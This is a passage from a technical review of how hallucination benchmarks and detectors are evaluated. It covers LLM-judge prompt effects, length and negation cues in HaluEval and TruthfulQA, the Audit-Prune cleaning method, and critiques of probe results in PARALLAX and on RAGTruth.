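| Mistral, TriviaQA | 29.0% → 53.8% | 64.8% → 69.7% |

The examples nearly tripled Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open according to ROUGE-L, but slightly reduced it according to the judge's labels. The examples probably taught the model to write short answers, which get higher ROUGE-L scores. Llama's accuracy also rose under ROUGE-L and fell under the judge, although part of the fall came from refusals, which rose from 139 to 692. On TriviaQA, the examples raised Mistral's accuracy by 5 percentage points under the judge, compared with 25 under ROUGE-L.

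### One judge, two instructions

When an LLM judge replaces ROUGE-L, researchers must decide what it should count as a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues tested different definitions by giving seven judges the same 900 answers with different prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination was any claim that the reference answer contradicted or didn't support, and judges were not to use outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, judges were to accept correct details missing from the reference and flag only contradictions and specific false claims.

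The table gives the kappa between four of the judges and the human annotator, who labelled the answers for factual correctness. Each of the last three columns covers one of the models that wrote them.

| Judge | Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 0.306 | 0.240 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 0.712 | 0.740 | 0.693 |
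| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.706 |
| GPT-5-mini | Faithfulness | 0.530 | 0.498 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5-mini | Factual correctness | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.626 |
| Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness | 0.370 | 0.227 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3-8B | Factual correctness | 0.303 | 0.470 | 0.218 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had accepted. A detector benchmark built on those labels would have only three "correct" answers to compare with the other 297. The cause was the prompt's strict instruction rather than a lack of ability, since the same model agreed with the annotator about as well as any other judge once the prompt changed.

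Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, because it already accepted most correct elaborations under the faithfulness prompt. That brought it close to the human labels, but it may also mean that Claude followed the prompt less literally. Nobody labelled the 900 answers for faithfulness, so the experiment can't show which model was better at judging it.

The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and included a step-by-step decision procedure, so its structure might have explained its higher agreement. To separate the effect of structure from that of the criterion, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of the factual-correctness prompt and a structured version of the faithfulness prompt, and ran all four with GPT-5-mini. The factual-correctness prompts reached kappas of 0.71 (short) and 0.74 (structured), compared with 0.41 (short) and 0.31 (structured) for the faithfulness prompts.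 The criterion accounted for most of the difference, and adding structure lowered agreement for the faithfulness prompt.

A better prompt didn't make every judge accurate. With the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B passed six simple test cases but missed 117 of 153 hallucinations in Mistral's real answers.

If the faithfulness prompt penalises true but unsupported details, removing those details should eliminate the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues had another model shorten 140 answers that both annotators had accepted, deleting everything except the core answer and rewriting nothing. After a human check, 138 pairs of original and shortened answers remained. One original answer said that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, "which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria", while the reference answer was just "Melbourne". The deletions cut the average length from 48.4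 words to 15.6.

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 52.9% of the original answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers changed from flagged to accepted, and four changed the other way. Elaboration was therefore a major cause of the false alarms, but not the only one, because GPT-5-mini still wrongly flagged 32 shortened answers.

### How reliable the second set of labels is

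Janiak and colleagues replaced ROUGE-L with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which could have a similar problem. Its prompt doesn't define a correct answer and relies on four graded examples. One of them accepts a full sentence about Robert Downey Jr. playing Iron Man, where the reference gives only the actor's name. This suggests that elaboration is acceptable, but the prompt has no explicit rule about details missing from the reference.

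Janiak and colleagues checked both sets of labels against three people's judgements of 200 Mistral answers from NQ-Open. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. They deliberately sought out cases in which the two labellers disagreed, so neither figure is an estimate of agreement on ordinary answers. The reported precision, recall and kappa values all fit the following counts:

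| | Hallucinations caught (of 70) | Acceptable answers flagged (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 67 | 24 |
| ROUGE-L | 67 | 100 |

These counts also show that the sample must have included some answers on which the labellers agreed. If they had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have been right each time, for a total of 200 right labels, but the total is 270.

The judge made about a quarter as many errors as ROUGE-L, which supports the general correction that Janiak and colleagues propose. But like ROUGE-L's errors, most of the judge's were false alarms (24, against three misses). If these fell mainly on long answers, the judge would have a weaker form of ROUGE-L's length bias, and its labels would still favour detectors that respond to length. This is plausible, because Valjakka and colleagues found that even much newer judges disagreed with the annotator more often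 on long answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, their three best judges disagreed on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. This is partly because long answers are harder to judge, since the two human annotators also agreed less on answers that had reached the length limit.

The same doubt applies to another finding by Janiak and colleagues, that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, because the judge's labels determined which answers counted as hallucinated. It also applies to small differences between detectors, such as 0.678 for eRank against 0.669 for Eigenscore. Semantic entropy leads both by a larger margin, but a ranking based on human labels would be more convincing.

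Judges also differ in how they treat refusals. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations. Valjakka and colleagues don't, and *CHORD* (2026), a paper on a new detector, groups them with correct answers. With five examples in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, and the judge accepted 18.3% of all its responses. Its hallucination rate was therefore 81.7% if refusals count as hallucinations and 59.4% if they don't.

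### Measures that disagree about mitigation

A labelling method that works on one dataset may fail on another. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic measures with existing labels from HaluEval and from Begin, a collection of dialogue replies that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to a supplied text. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, had a weighted F1 (an average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.83 on one part of Begin, where guessing scores 0.50 to 0.56. On HaluEval's dialogues it scored 0.49. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, scored above chance on every dataset, from 0.66 to 0.84. The HaluEval figures need some caution because people didn't assign those labels.

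A method can also score high while barely distinguishing faithful replies from unfaithful ones. In another part of Begin, about 83% of the replies were unfaithful. A model meant to check factual consistency labelled 2,949 of the 2,950 replies unfaithful and still got a weighted F1 of 0.75, almost as high as Critic's 0.77. Any report of agreement with human labels should therefore include how often the method assigns each label.

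Kulkarni and colleagues then asked which ways of reducing hallucination still appear to work when the measure changes. They used 37 models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, to generate answers for TruthfulQA and FaithDial, a dialogue dataset in which replies should stick to a supplied text. They tested each factor for significance 18 times, once for each of nine measures on each dataset.

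| Factor | Significant effects (of 18) | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) | 16 | Mostly fewer hallucinations |
| Choosing the most probable words instead of sampling at random | 17 | Mostly fewer hallucinations |
| Model size | 14 | Depends on the measure |

The first two effects largely held when the measure changed, but the benefit of larger models did not. Results improved with model size under ROUGE-L and the GPT-4o-mini judge, but a BERTScore measure of similarity to the supplied knowledge sometimes got worse, and Critic showed contradictory trends on the two datasets. Some of this conflict arose because Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their similarity scores but improved their results with Critic and the judge.

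Even the surviving effects are less certain than 16 or 17 results out of 18 might suggest, because the measures aren't independent. Kulkarni and colleagues had their judge choose among five descriptions of how an answer compared with the references. They counted the answer as hallucinated if the judge found that it contradicted the references, or that it was consistent with them but contained more than they did. ROUGE-L also penalises additional material. If instruction tuning or a different way of choosing words made answers stay closer to the references, the answers would score better on both measures, whether or not they contained fewer false statements.

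## Wording and length that reveal the correct answer

Some benchmarks avoid the need to label new answers by testing whether a system can tell prewritten right answers from wrong ones. But the right and wrong answers usually come from different sources or procedures, so they tend to differ in length and wording. A system can use these differences to pick out the right answers without knowing anything about the subject.

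### Length in HaluEval

The simplest cue is length. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, the right answers come from HotpotQA, while ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) classified answers longer than 27 characters as hallucinations and the rest as correct, and this rule was right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% when Li and colleagues asked it to judge the same kind of item by its content. Length rules also beat GPT-3.5 on HaluEval's dialogues (82.6% against 72.4%) and summaries (67.4% against 58.5%).

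The instructions that Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT probably explain part of the difference in length, since they allowed the wrong answer "about 5 more words" than the right one. ChatGPT far exceeded that allowance. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 11.2 words in the wrong answers and 2.3 in the right ones.

GPT-3.5's low score suggests that it wasn't relying on length, so this cue probably didn't inflate its result. But training a detector on HaluEval rewards it for learning the cue. The same applies to HaluBench, which reuses 10,000 of these items.

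In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues also noticed that wrong answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than correct ones, and took this as a sign of a fundamental relationship between verbosity and hallucination. HaluEval is weak evidence for this because ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers on request, under instructions that let it make them longer.

### How TruthfulQA scores answers

TruthfulQA's cues are subtler and depend on the format. Lin and colleagues designed the benchmark mainly for free generation, in which the model writes an answer and people judge whether it is true and whether it is informative. To save labour, they also trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to predict the human verdicts on truth, and reported 90–96% accuracy. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes another automatic score, which is the answer's similarity to the closest true reference answer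 minus its similarity to the closest false one.

Multiple choice is cheaper, and many researchers use it instead. It has three common scores, all based on the probabilities that the model assigns to the reference answers. Sun (2025), in *CHAIR*, defines them as follows:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer scores above every false answer.
- MC2 is Lin and colleagues' original score, the true answers' share of the total probability, averaged over questions.
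- MC3 is the share of true answers that score above every false answer, again averaged over questions.

Suppose a question has two true answers, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01, and two false ones, with probabilities of 0.02 each. The more probable true answer beats both false ones, so MC1 is 1. MC2 is 0.06 / 0.10, or 0.6. Only one of the two true answers beats both false ones, so MC3 is 0.5.

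*Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines the scores differently. A question scores 1 on MC2 if the true answers have a higher total probability than the false ones, and 1 on MC3 only if every true answer is more probable than every false one. Under these definitions, the same four probabilities would give an MC2 of 1 and an MC3 of 0. Comparing MC2 or MC3 across papers is therefore risky unless the definitions match.

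Even with fixed definitions, a method can improve one score and worsen another. Sun tested DoLa, a contrastive decoding method that compares a model's final layer with an earlier one. On Llama-3-8B, DoLa lowered MC1 from 0.41 to 0.38 but raised MC2 from 0.59 to 0.68.

In the original procedure, researchers append each answer to the question separately and record its probability. This favours short answers, as do the detectors that use the probability of a whole answer. In one of Sun's examples, a false answer of four tokens outscored three true answers of nine to thirteen tokens. Researchers now commonly put all the options in one prompt and have the model choose, which lets it compare them.

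### Solving TruthfulQA without the question

Comparing the options helps identify the correct answer because of how Lin and colleagues wrote them. They included many variations of the reference answers to match whatever a model might write. For false answers, they also searched the internet for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories. A multiple-choice question may therefore have several false options that are versions of the same myth, and only one true option.

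Turner and Kurzeja describe two tricks that exploit this. The first is to eliminate any option that implies another, because if it were correct, the other would be too, and only one option can be correct. The second is to pick the odd one out. Both tricks work on the question "Can water be turned into wine?"

| Option | Implies another option? | Odd one out? |
|---|---|---|
| No, water cannot be turned into wine | No | Yes, it is the only denial |
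| Yes, miracles allow water to be turned into wine | Yes, the last one | No |
| Yes, Jesus turned water into wine | Yes, the last one | No |
| Yes, water can be turned into wine | No | No |

Elimination leaves the first and last options, and the first is the odd one out. It is also the correct answer by the benchmark's standard, which counts only literal truth, not claims that hold within a religion or tradition.

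Turner applied the tricks to 256 questions in the MC1 format. The combined strategy is to rule out options with each trick and guess at random among those left.

| Strategy or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| Elimination where possible, otherwise guessing | 57.1% |
| GPT-4 at its release | 60% |
| Both tricks, as implemented | 66.6% |
| Always the odd one out | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.5% |
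| Both tricks, in theory | 79.6% |
| Best known result in November 2024 | 80.8% |

The theoretical figure relies on Turner's own labels for which options remain after each trick. In the implementation, Gemini 1.5 Pro did this labeling without access to the question, and it made mistakes.

Turner later corrected some of the numbers after a colleague, Alex Cloud, found a logical flaw in the elimination trick. Turner had originally claimed that elimination alone settles 38.2% of the questions, but changed this to a more cautious "at least 25%". The 79.6% may also be slightly too high, because Turner didn't relabel the 256 questions. The 66.6% is safer because it comes from running the strategy.

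The options still reveal the subject when the question is hidden. Anyone who reads the four options about wine can guess what the question was. Gemini was supposed to look only at how the options relate to one another, but its knowledge of the subject could have influenced which one seemed odd, so some of the 66.6% may reflect that knowledge.

### The authors' reply

In response, Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) presented a binary version of the benchmark in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. The model chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer. With only two options, neither can be the odd one out. They selected the incorrect answers by hand to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in format and length.

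They also argued that older results were probably still valid. They reported that models' scores on the two versions correlated closely, but gave no coefficient. Nearly all models did better on the binary version. They reasoned that capable models should have done better on the original if the extra options had been giving away the answer, and concluded that models weren't exploiting the cues to a significant extent. These tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no examples from the benchmark.

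The argument from higher binary scores is weaker than it seems, because guessing is also easier with two options. Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses the rest. Its guesses are right 22.4% of the time on the original version and 50% on the binary one. If shortcuts in the original version let it answer a share *s* of the questions it doesn't know, that version is easier only when *s* + 0.224(1 − *s*) > 0.5, which requires *s* to exceed about 36%. Higher binary scores therefore make heavy use of shortcuts unlikely but are compatible with moderate use. A close correlation doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because the models that know the most may also be the best at spotting cues.

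The authors still recommended the binary version, in case future models did exploit the cues.

### Cues that survived the redesign

The binary version of TruthfulQA also contains cues to the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the dataset to pick the correct answer from the options alone, without the questions. It was right 83% of the time on the other half.

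The 83% may reflect knowledge as well as style. One TruthfulQA question asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that the seeds pass through your digestive system, and the false one is that you grow watermelons in your stomach. A model that knows some biology can choose correctly without seeing the question. Some filters discard items that a model can answer from the options alone, but Namjoo and colleagues argue that on truthfulness benchmarks such success largely reflects knowledge of the world.

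They therefore used a classifier too simple to know any facts. It sees six features of each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

Namjoo and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which weights and adds up the features, on the 790 pairs in the binary version. The other 27 questions have no selected incorrect answer. They kept both answers to each question together, in either the training data or the test data. The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715.

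Most of the signal came from the two negation features, without which the AUROC fell to 0.592. The table shows how many of the 790 correct and 790 incorrect answers contain each of the three most revealing words.

| Word | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| no | 195 | 49 |
| not | 96 | 38 |
| nothing | 61 | 0 |

The effort to match lengths was more successful, as correct answers average 9.4 words and incorrect ones 8.6.

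The six features capture less than Qwen3-4B could learn, but what they capture is clearly style. They capture much more in HaluEval's question-answering part, where the AUROC is 0.973. Without the features for length and word variety, the AUROC drops to 0.544, close to guessing.

### Audit-Prune

Namjoo and colleagues also propose an algorithm called Audit-Prune to clean such datasets. It removes the pairs that do the most to make the six features informative.

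1. Train the six-feature classifier on all the pairs. Its weight β for each feature *f* measures how much it relies on that feature.
2. For each pair *i*, subtract the incorrect answer's features from the correct answer's and divide by the standard deviation of each feature. Call this gap Δz. Calculate the average gap for the whole dataset in the same way.
3. Score the pair by adding up |β| × |Δz| over the features, but count a feature only if the pair's gap has the same sign as the average gap.
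4. Remove the pair with the highest score, retrain the classifier and recalculate the scores. Repeat until the AUROC on held-out answers is no higher than a chosen threshold.
5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that leave the AUROC at or below the threshold. Stop when no more can return.

Suppose the classifier gives negation count a weight of 1 and word count a weight of 0.2 (both invented for illustration), and that correct answers on average have more of both. In the pair "No, water cannot be turned into wine" and "Yes, water can be turned into wine", the first answer is correct and has two more negations but the same number of words. If the standard deviation for negations is 0.5, that gap is 4 standard deviations, so the pair scores 1 × 4, or 4. In the watermelon pair, neither answer has a negation, but the correct one is two words longer. If the standard deviation for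 length is 4 words, that pair scores 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The algorithm would remove the wine pair long before the watermelon pair. A pair in which only the *incorrect* answer contained a negation would score 0 for negation, because it goes against the pattern of correct answers having more negations.

Recalculating the scores after each removal was important. When Namjoo and colleagues instead ranked the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUROC never fell below 0.583.

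With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune cut the 790 pairs to 387 and then restored 89. The resulting dataset, TruthfulQA-476, has an AUROC of 0.528, and the classifier's accuracy on it is 52.2%. The algorithm chose the pairs to make the AUROC low, so these figures aren't independent evidence that the dataset is clean, and they cover only six features. A filtered dataset can still contain shortcuts. GoldenSwag, a filtered version of the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag, was made partly to reduce them, but Chandak and colleagues report that a model trained on the options alone reached 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

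Models rank in roughly the same order on the cleaned dataset as on the full one. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between scores on the 476 cleaned pairs and scores on the full set was 0.915. Random subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full set, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set.

Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the reference. They tested this on difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify. Multiple-choice results agreed poorly with the program's results, at 0.26 on a scale similar to kappa, while a matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. For TruthfulQA, this would mean returning to free generation, where answers are difficult to label. Matching also works best when a question has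 one correct answer, and many TruthfulQA questions have several.

### When "no" is the right answer

One objection is that negation belongs in TruthfulQA, because its questions are about misconceptions and the right reply to a misconception is often "no" or "nothing happens". Namjoo and colleagues concede that a negative answer is often appropriate. If the objection is right, the classifier has detected a real property of the subject matter, and removing the pairs discards good questions.

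The removals were uneven, which supports the objection. Only 6 of 22 pairs about superstitions remain, along with 3 of 16 about nutrition and 1 of 10 about politics, compared with all 9 in the "subjective" category and 12 of 13 about advertising. Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad, and every category keeps at least one pair, but TruthfulQA-476 is a somewhat different test, with fewer questions about false folk beliefs.

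The objection justifies the individual questions, but it doesn't make the score reliable. A model that denied everything would do well on many of these pairs even if it couldn't distinguish false beliefs from true ones. It would also deny surprising things that are true, and a benchmark can detect this only if it has enough questions on which the sceptical answer is wrong. Adding such questions would be better than deleting the others, though writing and checking them takes more work.

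### What a method can learn from such pairs

Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for zero-shot tests and suspected that including examples in the prompt would produce scores that overstate a model's truthfulness. Researchers have trained on it anyway, including for steering methods. Training can teach a model to exploit cues that it ignores zero-shot. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with up to ten options, Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B answered 23% correctly when prompted with only the options and 41% after training on them.

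Namjoo and colleagues trained probes on nine models to separate TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect answers, then tested them on 131 new pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The new pairs reverse the style, so that the true answer is a plain statement and the false one has the negations and hedges. For example, the true answer about juice cleanses is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets", and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice".

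| Model | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on 476 random pairs | Trained on the cleaned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

Five of the nine probes scored below chance after training on the full dataset, so they must have learned style to some extent. Training on the cleaned pairs improved eight of the nine, but only five improvements were statistically significant. The random subsets show that the smaller amount of training data doesn't explain the improvements.

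The reversed pairs are deliberately adversarial, built around the same features that Audit-Prune targets. Namjoo and colleagues also had a language model write 131 ordinary pairs, telling it not to think about style. On these, the probes trained on all of TruthfulQA scored between 53% and 68%, and cleaning the training data did not significantly change any probe's score. Cleaning therefore made the probes harder to mislead but no better at recognising truth in ordinary text.

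A gain on TruthfulQA doesn't have to come from style, though. Sun's method, CHAIR, trains a small classifier on how an answer's probability develops through the model's layers. Trained on TruthfulQA, it raised Llama-3-8B's MC1 score by 0.11 but its accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, by only 0.02. Trained on MMLU, it still raised the TruthfulQA score by 0.09, although the MMLU answers were single option letters, which contain no negations or hedges to learn from. Most of the gain on TruthfulQA therefore probably has a source other than style, even though the small gain on MMLU looks like the result of learning one dataset's quirks. That source could be a real signal of truth, or the classifier might partly correct the original scoring's bias towards short answers.

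These cues can also affect the data that researchers use to build a method. Turner and Kurzeja examined paired answers that Panickssery and colleagues had created to find a steering direction for hallucination. They found that the shorter answer was correct 65% of the time, so a direction derived from these pairs might partly represent length.

In Turner's analysis, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 95.5% of the original multiple-choice questions correctly after seeing 256 examples in its prompt, while the best result known at the time was 80.8%. The model may have learned from the examples that the odd one out is usually correct, but there are other explanations. The examples also show how the benchmark judges truth, for instance that it counts a claim about the personality of Libras as false. They make up nearly a third of the 817 questions, so some probably resemble the ones in the test. Because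 the questions and answers had been public since 2021, Gemini may also have seen them in training. Giving the model the same 256 examples and then testing it on new questions with the cues reversed would help show how much of the 95.5% comes from stylistic cues.

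## Hallucination detectors under controls and on new datasets

A probe's training rewards any pattern in the activations that matches the labels, so the probe can learn the style of an answer instead of its truth, as Namjoo and colleagues showed with reversed pairs. To help reveal what a detector has learned, researchers can compare it with a control that uses only the text or test it on a new dataset.

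### Training a probe

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, describe the usual procedure. A model answers a set of questions, and an LLM judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. For each answer *i*, the researchers record *h*ᵢ, the activations of one layer at the end of the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B this is a list of 3,584 numbers. The probe consists of 3,584 weights, θ, and a constant, *b*. Training chooses the values that minimise

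(1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(θ·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where N is the number of answers and yᵢ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The first part is small when θ·h + b is positive for correct answers and negative for incorrect ones. The second part discourages large weights.

Suppose a model had only two activations, with values of 2 and −1 for some answer, and the probe had weights of 1 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5. The answer's score would be 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which gives an estimated 73% chance that the answer is correct. An answer with this score adds 0.31 to the sum if it is correct and 1.31 if it is incorrect, so training on an incorrect answer would shift the weights to lower its score.

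The weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers often call a truth direction. The name can mislead, because the direction separates examples according to their training labels, which may not track truth.

Who wrote the answers also matters. Azizian and colleagues had each model write its own. Many other tests give the model a prepared answer to read, such as one of the wrong answers that ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval. This avoids labelling, but the activations then reflect how the model processes text it didn't write. A probe might learn that wrong answers are long, which does little to help catch the model's own errors. Other tests fall in between, with the model reading answers that another model wrote without being asked to make mistakes. Those errors are natural, but the reading model's activations can't directly show whether the writing model was uncertain.

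### PARALLAX

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets. It classifies HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical set MedHallu and a set of legal questions as "teacher-forced", meaning that the prompt contains the answers, and RAGTruth and HaluBench as freely generated. The table shows some of the detectors' AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
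|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (a probe on one layer) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT (a probe on differences between four layers) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance (a probe on variation across ten samples) | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions among ten samples) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the way benchmarks are built explains much of the field's reported progress. They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and their own method, DRIFT, reached about 0.91, and each averaged about 0.88 across twelve models. They treat the HaluBench result as the main positive result to survive their controls.

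A second run of DRIFT on HaluEval suggests that prepared answers inflate scores. The AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote the answers itself instead of being given prepared ones. The new answers needed new labels, which could account for part of the drop, but the drop is probably too large for labelling to explain all of it.

The RAGTruth result is weaker than the summary suggests. The full results include scores of 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for another probe, PRISM, both outside the stated range. All 22 detectors were run only on Llama-3.3-70B. For the other eleven models, only a handful were run, and only on TruthfulQA and HaluBench, so the RAGTruth figures come from a single model.

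Llama-3.3-70B also didn't write the answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B as the writers of RAGTruth's question-answering responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used RAGTruth's human labels, which belong to those responses, so they must have run Llama-3.3-70B on other models' answers. Some of the detectors may have failed because they used activations from a model that hadn't written the answers.

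The text-only control raises a different problem. Its formula is

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref))

where r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref the reference answer. TF-IDF represents a text by the words in it and gives more weight to rare ones, and the cosine measures how far two such representations overlap. As printed, the formula gives one number for each pair of answers. AUROC needs a separate score for each answer, and if both answers in every pair received the same score, the result would be exactly 0.5.

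Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain how the control distinguishes the two answers. If it compared each answer with the reference, and the correct answer were the reference, the AUROC would be close to 1 on every paired dataset, but it is 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Such a control would also be unfair, since a detector doesn't normally have the reference. The 0.98 for HaluEval is therefore hard to interpret. However, the conclusion that HaluEval's labels can be predicted from the text alone doesn't depend on it, because the six surface features of Namjoo and colleagues reached 0.973 on that dataset.

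### What the HaluBench score measures

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench as freely generated answers that an LLM judge labelled. Ravi and colleagues, who built it, describe something else:

| Source of items | Number | Origin of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | HotpotQA's right answers and ChatGPT's deliberately wrong ones |
| Four question-answering datasets | 4,000 | Right answers, half of them altered by GPT-4o |
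| RAGTruth | 900 | Ordinary model responses |

Of the items, 6% are natural responses. A random sample of 500 items, the number used in PARALLAX, would contain about 336 from HaluEval and 30 from RAGTruth.

Namjoo and colleagues confirmed that the HaluEval items appear word for word in HaluBench, with their original labels. On those 10,000 items, their six surface features reached an AUROC of 0.971 without the question or the source text, higher than the 0.91 that the two probes got on HaluBench from the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model. The main reason for thinking that the probes didn't rely on style was the assumption that HaluBench had no stylistic cues. This result shows that it does have them, but doesn't prove that the probes used them.

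PARALLAX's own control provides similar evidence. It scored 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than on TruthfulQA (0.69) or MedHallu (0.71), although a summary diagram in the paper gives its score on freely generated data as about 0.50. Hussain and Kantarcioglu count DRIFT's result as valid because it beats the control by 0.14, but if the control captures only some of the text cues, DRIFT could still be relying on others.

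Several other results would make sense if the probes had learned something simple. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, did almost as well on HaluBench as Llama-3.3-70B (0.90 against 0.915 with DRIFT). Performance barely changed when the number of training examples fell to 20. DRIFT also transferred better from HaluEval to HaluBench, at 0.725, than between any other pair of datasets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu present this as transfer between datasets of the same type, but they had classified HaluEval as teacher-forced and HaluBench as freely generated. The items that the two datasets share are a more likely explanation.

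SAPLMA's score of 0.54 on HaluEval is harder to explain. If two-thirds of the HaluBench sample came from HaluEval, then both answers would be from HaluEval in 4/9 of the pairs used to calculate AUROC. If SAPLMA ranked only 54% of those pairs correctly, its AUROC on the sample could be at most about 0.80, even with every other pair ranked correctly (4/9 × 0.54 + 5/9). It scored 0.91. Either the sample contained fewer HaluEval items than a random one would, or SAPLMA performed very differently on the same items in the two tests. The second is plausible, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their HaluEval prompts as containing both the right and the wrong answer, while a HaluBench item has only one.

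Running the six-feature classifier on the same 500 items would show how much of the 0.91 depends on activations. Separate scores for the RAGTruth items would also help. Both probes scored slightly below 0.5 on RAGTruth itself, so there is little reason to expect that the natural part of HaluBench produced the high score.

### A shortcut in natural data

Natural responses don't guarantee a fair test either. Other researchers have reported AUROCs above 0.7 on RAGTruth, and Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, traced much of this to the mixture of tasks. RAGTruth combines question answering, summaries and a data-to-text task, in which a model describes a business from a structured record. For Llama-2-7B, the reported results imply a test set with these numbers:

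| Task | Responses | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 150 | 123 |
| Question answering | 150 | 52 |
| Summaries | 150 | 51 |

Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 others (12%). The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of the share of hallucinations it catches and the share of correct responses it does not flag, which here is (0.54 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.71. SAPLMA scored 0.70 on the same data. ReDeEP, a detector that measures how much a model draws on the source text and how much on its memory, scored 0.73 to 0.75.

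One version of ReDeEP scored 0.40 on data-to-text, 0.64 on question answering and 0.58 on summaries, but 0.73 on the three combined. The combined score can exceed all three because it includes pairs of responses from different tasks, and a detector can rank many of those pairs correctly by recognising the task. The task is easy to recognise from activations. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe to identify the data-to-text prompts, which are in JSON, and it was right every time.

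They don't blame the dataset, since Niu and colleagues had reported results separately for each task. The problem arises when later researchers combine them.

Some signal remains within the tasks. An ordinary linear probe on Llama-2-7B, one of the models that wrote RAGTruth's responses, reached 0.64 to 0.69 with the best layer for each task, and 0.56 to 0.60 with the settings that worked best on all three tasks combined. These scores are better than most of PARALLAX's on RAGTruth, possibly because the model was processing its own responses, but they are still low for deciding which answers to withhold.

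### Transfer between datasets

A detector that has learned to recognise a task should fail when the task changes. Azizian and colleagues report that Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes on a wide variety of question-answering datasets and found that the probes didn't generalise. Azizian's team then looked for the reason.

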